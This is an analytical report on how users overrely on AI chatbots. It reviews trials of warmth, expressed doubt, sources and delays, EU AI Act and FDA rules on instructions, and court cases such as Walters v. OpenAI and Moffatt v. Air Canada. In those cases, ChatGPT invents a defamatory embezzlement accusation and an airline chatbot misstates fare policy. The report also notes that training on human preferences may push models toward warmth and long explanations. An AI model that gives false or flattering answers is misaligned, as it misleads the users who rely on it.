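The estimated effect of warmth was almost as large when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057) as when it was wrong, the case the researchers emphasise. Only the result for wrong answers met the usual significance threshold, but both were close to it. A simpler reading is that a warm tone makes people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. The researchers also adjusted for how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, which people rated after reading its answer. Warmth could have influenced that rating, so the adjustment may have distorted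 the estimated effect of warmth.

The search button did not solve the problem either. Eighty-two people visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none, which suggests that checking was mostly a habit rather than a response to a doubtful answer. Visiting more websites was not associated with better accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions on which online sources disagree, such as the year in which a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Checking the answer to such a question takes effort and may still lead to the wrong answer. In the inequality above, *d* is low, so making the search easier achieves little.

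### How these changes compare with a warning

Changes to the answer or the interface did not clearly reduce overreliance more than a good disclaimer can. The rate at which people followed wrong answers fell by 8 percentage points with first-person doubt, 15 with impersonal doubt, 10 with sources, and 16 with forced thinking on its more favourable measure. The fixed disclaimer in Bo and colleagues' trial lowered the rate by 12 points on law-test questions. The tasks differ too much to rank these methods.

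The case for including sources is the strongest, because they helped people follow right answers as well as reject wrong ones. The engineers' order of preference applies more clearly to measures that need no attention from the user, such as limited permissions, than to a link that most people never open.

### Objections

The most obvious objection to these changes is that they take time. A 30-second wait for each of 20 answers a day adds up to about 60 hours a year. Sources also slow people down. For 100 answers with explanations, 90 of them right, adding sources would take users about 24 more minutes and produce about two more correct results, at the rates in the 2025 trial. That delay is worthwhile for a court filing but not for a trivia question, so a sensible product would slow users down only where errors do serious harm.

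Models also need to express doubt about the answers that are likely to be wrong. Earlier research cited by Kim and colleagues found that the confidence and doubt language models expressed matched their accuracy poorly. Newer models may do better, but misplaced doubt, like a general warning, does more harm as models improve. The table applies the rates from the medical trial to 100 answers, 90 of them right.

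| Where doubt appears | Correct results, first-person doubt | Correct results, impersonal doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 87.3 | 88.6 |
| On every answer | 85.5 | 79.6 |
| Only on the 10 wrong answers | 88.2 | 90.1 |

Expressing doubt in every answer makes results worse, and even expressing it in only the wrong answers gains just one or two correct results. People would probably respond more strongly once they learned that doubt reliably signals an error, but participants in the trial had no way to discover this.

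Companies also have commercial reasons not to add expressions of doubt or delays. People who saw answers with first-person doubt wanted to use the system less (2.91 out of 5, against 3.25 for plain answers). Impersonal doubt caused no such drop, but it did not significantly improve accuracy. In the 2025 trial, explanations raised ratings of how well an answer was justified from below 3 to about 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that models explain themselves by default because developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer longer answers. The same pressure may favour warmth. If only one company adds doubt or delays, it risks losing users to competitors, even if its users would make fewer mistakes.

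### Fixed answers and older models

Few of these results come from people using a current assistant freely:

- The medical trial used fixed answers that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing had produced in July 2023.
- The trial of explanations and sources used fixed text from ChatGPT-4o and the search engine Perplexity, collected in mid-2024.
- The fact-checking trial used prepared output from a small open model, Qwen2.5.
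- The maze and meal studies simulated the AI.
- Only the trial of warmth let people chat with a live model, and its first answers were prepared in advance.

In the trials that report an error rate, the AI was wrong on a quarter to a half of the questions. Current assistants make far fewer errors on simple factual questions. Yazan and colleagues planned to reuse questions that earlier AI search tools had failed, but newer models answered most of them correctly, so the researchers had to write five of their six questions themselves.

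The size of the effects is therefore unlikely to carry over. When errors are rare, people have less reason to open a source, and a forced pause mostly delays right answers. The finding that people check more when checking is easy should hold for longer, because it depends more on human effort than on any particular model. The next step for an assistant that already cites sources would be to show each claim beside the exact passage cited for it, so that a reader could compare the two in seconds.

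None of the trials of chatbots and search tools followed people beyond a short session, so they can't show whether the effects last. For example, someone who uses a 30-second wait to think about the question on the first day may use it to read email by the tenth.

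## What the law requires of instructions and how courts treat warnings

Experimental trials measure whether a warning or a redesigned answer changes what people do, but few laws require companies to provide such evidence. Most require companies to supply the information, and courts later decide how much a warning reduces a company's liability.

### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed rules on instructions only for "high-risk" systems. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing, and some AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The duties fall on providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and on deployers, the organisations and professionals who use it.

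| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Support the AI literacy of staff | Already applies |
| 13 | Providers of high-risk systems | Supply instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Make human oversight possible, including awareness of automation bias | Same dates |
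| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Follow the instructions and assign competent overseers | Same dates |

The Future of Life Institute's *Article 13* gives the later dates alongside the legal text. They come from the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months and those for Annex I products by a year, and nobody can measure what the duties achieve until they apply. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and late national preparations made compliance harder than expected.

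The European Commission's official text of *Article 13* lists what the instructions must contain. They must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could lower that accuracy. They must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger people and, "when appropriate", how well the system performs for particular groups. Much of this information is specific, so a notice that AI can make mistakes would not be enough. The instructions must also be concise and complete, which is difficult for a system with many weaknesses. A deployer's staff may never see them.

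Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must enable the people who supervise the system to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. A regulator can check whether a stop button works or whether a manual mentions the bias, but can't easily check whether a radiologist is still aware of it at the end of a long shift. Awareness may not be enough either. When Spearing's group warned readers about AI, the readers trusted it less but still reasoned from its article.

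Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, examine how hard this awareness duty is to enforce. They argue that the Act focuses on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. However thoroughly a provider describes this bias, the hospital decides how long a radiologist has to review each scan.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to take appropriate measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The provider's instructions are therefore binding on the deployer. If the instructions require a person to review every rejected job application, an employer that skips the review may be breaking the law.

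### Which cases fall outside these duties

These articles would do little for most of the people in the incident record. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) defines instructions for use as information for the deployer, and its definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a "personal non-professional activity". The hikers on Mount Shasta and the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide would therefore not have been deployers. Lawyers who draft briefs with a chatbot use it professionally, but the high-risk category for the justice system covers tools for courts, not for the parties' lawyers.

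Driver assistance is also largely outside the scheme. Cars belong to a group of products in Annex I whose safety is governed by separate EU laws, so only a few of the Act's articles apply to them directly, and these do not include Articles 13, 14 and 26.

For facial recognition, Article 14 of the EU AI Act goes further than requiring a warning. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But EU or national lawmakers can exempt the police if they consider the requirement disproportionate. The rule doesn't specify what the two people must look at. If both compare the same two pictures, they may repeat the software's mistake, as the witness in Robert Williams's case did. Detroit's settlement is stricter on this point because it requires independent evidence.

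### A weaker duty to train

Article 4 covers many more people, including office workers who use ordinary chatbots. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. Since July 2026, they have had to take measures to "support the development" of literacy, but the new text explicitly exempts them from guaranteeing any specific level for anyone. Lawmakers justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), concludes that "no specific outcome is required".

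The change lowers the standard but removes little testing, because the original article didn't require any. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, had already explained in its guidance on that article that employers did not have to measure what their staff knew.

According to *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, an organisation needs no standard course, certificate or AI officer, but a lack of literacy can still count as a breach of its duty of care, especially if someone comes to harm. The regulator therefore recommends recording the type of training, its content and length, and who took part. It also recommends evaluating whether the measures met their objectives, which is the only part of the advice that could show whether training works.

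Sullivan & Cromwell tracked its compulsory AI training, so it could easily have produced attendance records. Such records could help an employer defend itself even if the training had changed nobody's behaviour.

### Whether anyone must show that instructions work

None of these four articles requires a provider or deployer to prove that instructions or training change what people do. Article 13 requires information that is "comprehensible to deployers". A provider could test this by asking some deployers questions about the information, but the article does not require such a test, and comprehension is only one of the steps needed for a document to prevent an error.

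Article 9 of the EU AI Act, on risk management, comes closest to requiring providers to test their instructions on users. It requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to control the risks they can't eliminate, and to supply information and, where appropriate, training. This is close to safety engineers' order of preference, in which warnings come last. Providers must also test their systems to find the most suitable risk management measures. A strict regulator might ask for user tests of the instructions as part of that testing, and the technical standards still in preparation could require them, but the article does not mention them.

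EU lawmakers have required effective safeguards in another area. The Digital Omnibus bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images, including systems that could foreseeably produce them and lack adequate safeguards. According to its explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such images. Under the same law, however, employers need not guarantee any level of AI literacy.

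Part of the difference is practical. A tester can send an image generator thousands of requests in an afternoon and count the failures, whereas testing a manual takes people, time and realistic tasks.

### Tests of labelling for medical devices

Medical device makers in the United States sometimes have to run such tests. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance in 2016 that treats labelling and training as part of a device's user interface. In a validation test, at least 15 people from each group of intended users work under realistic conditions on the tasks in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Observers record errors and close calls, then ask participants what led to them. If people misread an instruction, the maker can rewrite it or change the device before applying for approval.

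Some FDA rules apply this approach to software that analyses medical data:

- For software that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina, the maker must test how the training programme affects users' performance. The FDA created this category in 2018 for an AI product that screens for diabetic eye disease.
- For heart-rhythm software that people use without a prescription, such as an app on a watch, tests must show that users can operate it correctly after reading only the labelling. They must also understand the result and know when to seek medical care.
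- For software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, the maker must show that readers perform better with it when they follow the instructions.

The first rule comes closest to requiring proof that documentation changes behaviour. The third rule tests the software and its instructions together, so readers might perform better even if the instructions had no effect.

These tests can miss rare mistakes. If one user in ten makes a particular mistake, a group of 15 has about a 79% chance of including at least one who does. If one user in 100 makes it, the chance is about 14%. The tests also take place before sale, often in a single session, so they can't show whether a radiologist will gradually come to accept the software's marks out of habit. Not every AI device needs such a test. Many reach the market because they are similar enough to an existing product, and the FDA expects this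 kind of evidence mainly where a user's mistake could cause serious harm.

The larger limit is that the rules cover only products that legally count as medical devices, which depends on their intended use. A company can state that its general chatbot is not meant for diagnosis, as OpenAI's terms did when doctors published the bromide case. If regulators accept that statement, it helps keep the chatbot outside the rules under which someone might have tested whether users understand the chatbot. But a disclaimer doesn't settle the matter, because the FDA can also consider advertising and other evidence of the company's intent.

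Similarly, the AI Act's definition of a system's intended purpose includes "promotional or sales materials and statements" as well as the instructions. A provider that advertises a tool for screening job applicants would therefore struggle to rely on a line in the manual that warns against that use.

### A warning that helped the company

Where no rule requires testing a warning, its value often becomes clear only in court. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the court gave considerable weight to a warning. In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open his link, but then produced a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl learned within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and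 never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds:

1. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. ChatGPT's notices warned of inaccurate information, and it had told Riehl that it could not open the link.
2. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. The company's work to reduce errors and its warnings to users counted in its favour.
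3. Walters had no loss for which he could recover damages.

The notices mattered to the first two grounds, but the court could have decided the case on the third without them. The ruling also comes from a trial court, so other courts need not follow it.

The case is weak evidence that such notices protect users. Riehl did not rely on the false summary, but he had good reasons to doubt it apart from the notices, including a copy of the real complaint and earlier experience with fictional answers. Defamation law asks how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, so a warning can help the company even if it doesn't change what most readers do. Walters, whom the summary falsely accused, had no chance to heed a notice on Riehl's screen.

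### Correct information that did not help

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which stated the opposite. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer and bought full-price tickets, and the airline later refused the claim.

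In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its chatbot and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. Blanchard and colleagues recount that the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate entity and held the airline responsible even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

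That reasoning conflicts with the instruction many chatbots display to "check important info". Trials of sources are meant to make checking easier, but Moffatt could already check the answer by clicking one link. Most people don't open such links, and the tribunal did not think Moffatt had been careless.

The two decisions are compatible because Cason had to decide what a sceptical journalist could reasonably believe about a document that ChatGPT said it could not open, while the tribunal had to decide whether a customer could trust an airline about its own fares. Air Canada's defence rested on a correct page elsewhere, so the decision doesn't settle whether a clear warning with every chatbot answer would have changed the outcome. Such a warning might have made Moffatt's reliance look less reasonable, but the tribunal might also have thought it unfair for a company to offer a service for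 answering questions and then disclaim the answers.

Blanchard and colleagues conclude that the protection a disclosure gives an organisation "appears limited". They cite *Moffatt* and the sanctions on lawyers for filing invented citations without verifying them.

A disclaimer is also a weak defence for exaggerated advertising. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. In one resulting case, DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as equivalent to a human lawyer without evidence.

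Warnings were not a complete defence for Tesla in the Key Largo case either. Unless Tesla's appeal succeeds, the case shows that a company can warn a user many times and still be partly liable for what its product let him do. A car's alerts do, however, differ from a notice below a chatbot's answer.

### What the law assumes about readers

Courts differ partly because product liability law contains two views of warnings. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential 1965 summary of American law, states that a seller who gives a warning may reasonably assume that people will read and heed it. Under this view, a product is not defective if it is safe when used as the warning directs. The assumption is generous, because few people open licence agreements or check AI answers.

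The 1998 *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* rejects its predecessor's position on warnings. Where a company could reasonably adopt a safer design, a warning is generally not a substitute, because users may miss the warning, forget it or fail to act on it. States can follow either version or neither, so the same warning may protect a company more in one court than in another.

The EU has moved towards the second view. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must consider a product's instructions when deciding whether it is defective, but according to the directive's explanatory text, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Someone harmed by an AI product in private use may therefore have a claim even where the AI Act's rules on instructions don't apply.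 They would still have to show that the product was defective, and a wrong answer doesn't always prove that.

### Protecting users or blaming them

Critics of documentation worry that it protects the company more than the user. A company can write "verify all outputs" with almost no effort and point to it if something goes wrong, but the user or deployer has to verify every answer for as long as they use the product. Under the AI Act, the provider writes the instructions and benefits from making them broad, while Article 26 makes the deployer responsible for following them.

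The Act also lets the developer of an ordinary AI system limit its duties by clearly specifying that nobody is to change the system into a high-risk one. Without that statement, a company that makes such a change becomes the provider, and the original developer must cooperate with it, which now explicitly includes passing on "known limitations and failure modes" where relevant. With the statement, the developer has no such duty. This is reasonable for a developer that never intended a high-risk use, but a company that builds a high-risk product against the developer's wishes may not learn where the system fails.

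In a 2026 Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 experts surveyed over three anonymous rounds placed most of the responsibility for AI risks on developers and governance bodies rather than users. For nearly all of the 24 risks, users had median vulnerability ratings of 4 or 5 out of 5 and at most "moderate" responsibility. The paper's discussion, however, describes users' responsibility as moderate to high for many risks. One expert warned that holding the people affected by AI responsible "risks reinforcing harm by misplacing accountability".

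Overreliance and unsafe use ranked eighth when the experts chose their three greatest concerns, but only 20th by severity. This may be because all the experts chose top concerns, while only those with relevant expertise rated a risk's severity. The severity scale may also have missed some of the harm. It covered harms such as deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, but had no category for emotional dependence or lost skills.

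The study measures opinion, and the experts were not asked which safeguards work. Its single rating of responsibility also combined three questions: who ought to act, who is able to, and whose conduct contributes to the harm. Users contribute to overreliance, so an expert could rate their responsibility fairly high without thinking that a warning would help them. Some experts put more weight on users. One, writing about the related risk of handing key decisions to AI, treated the user as "primarily responsible" and wanted better AI literacy and critical thinking.

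The best case for documentation is that deployers can't supervise a system properly if nobody tells them where it fails. Suppose a hospital uses AI to look for tumours on chest X-rays. Of 1,000 X-rays that show a tumour, 800 come from fixed machines, where the AI misses 5% (40 tumours), and 200 come from portable ones, where it misses 30% (60 tumours). The overall miss rate of 10% gives the hospital no reason to treat portable images differently, but if it knows both rates, it can send every portable image to a second radiologist. People would then recheck a fifth of the images and have another chance to find 60% of the missed tumours.

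In this example, one manager has to read the instructions once and then change the procedure for everyone, so the radiologists don't need to remember a warning with each image. Deployers can use specific information in the same way to block unsuitable tasks, limit an agent's permissions or decide not to buy the system. The city's law firm in *Withers* could have required a second search for every Mississippi case if whoever bought the research tool had known about the gap in its coverage.

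Deployers may also not act on the information. An expert in the Delphi study wrote that firms buying AI models "can and will ignore even effective mitigations" for overreliance, and that the responsibility is then theirs. If the instructions describe the weakness, a court or regulator at least has evidence that the firm knew about it.
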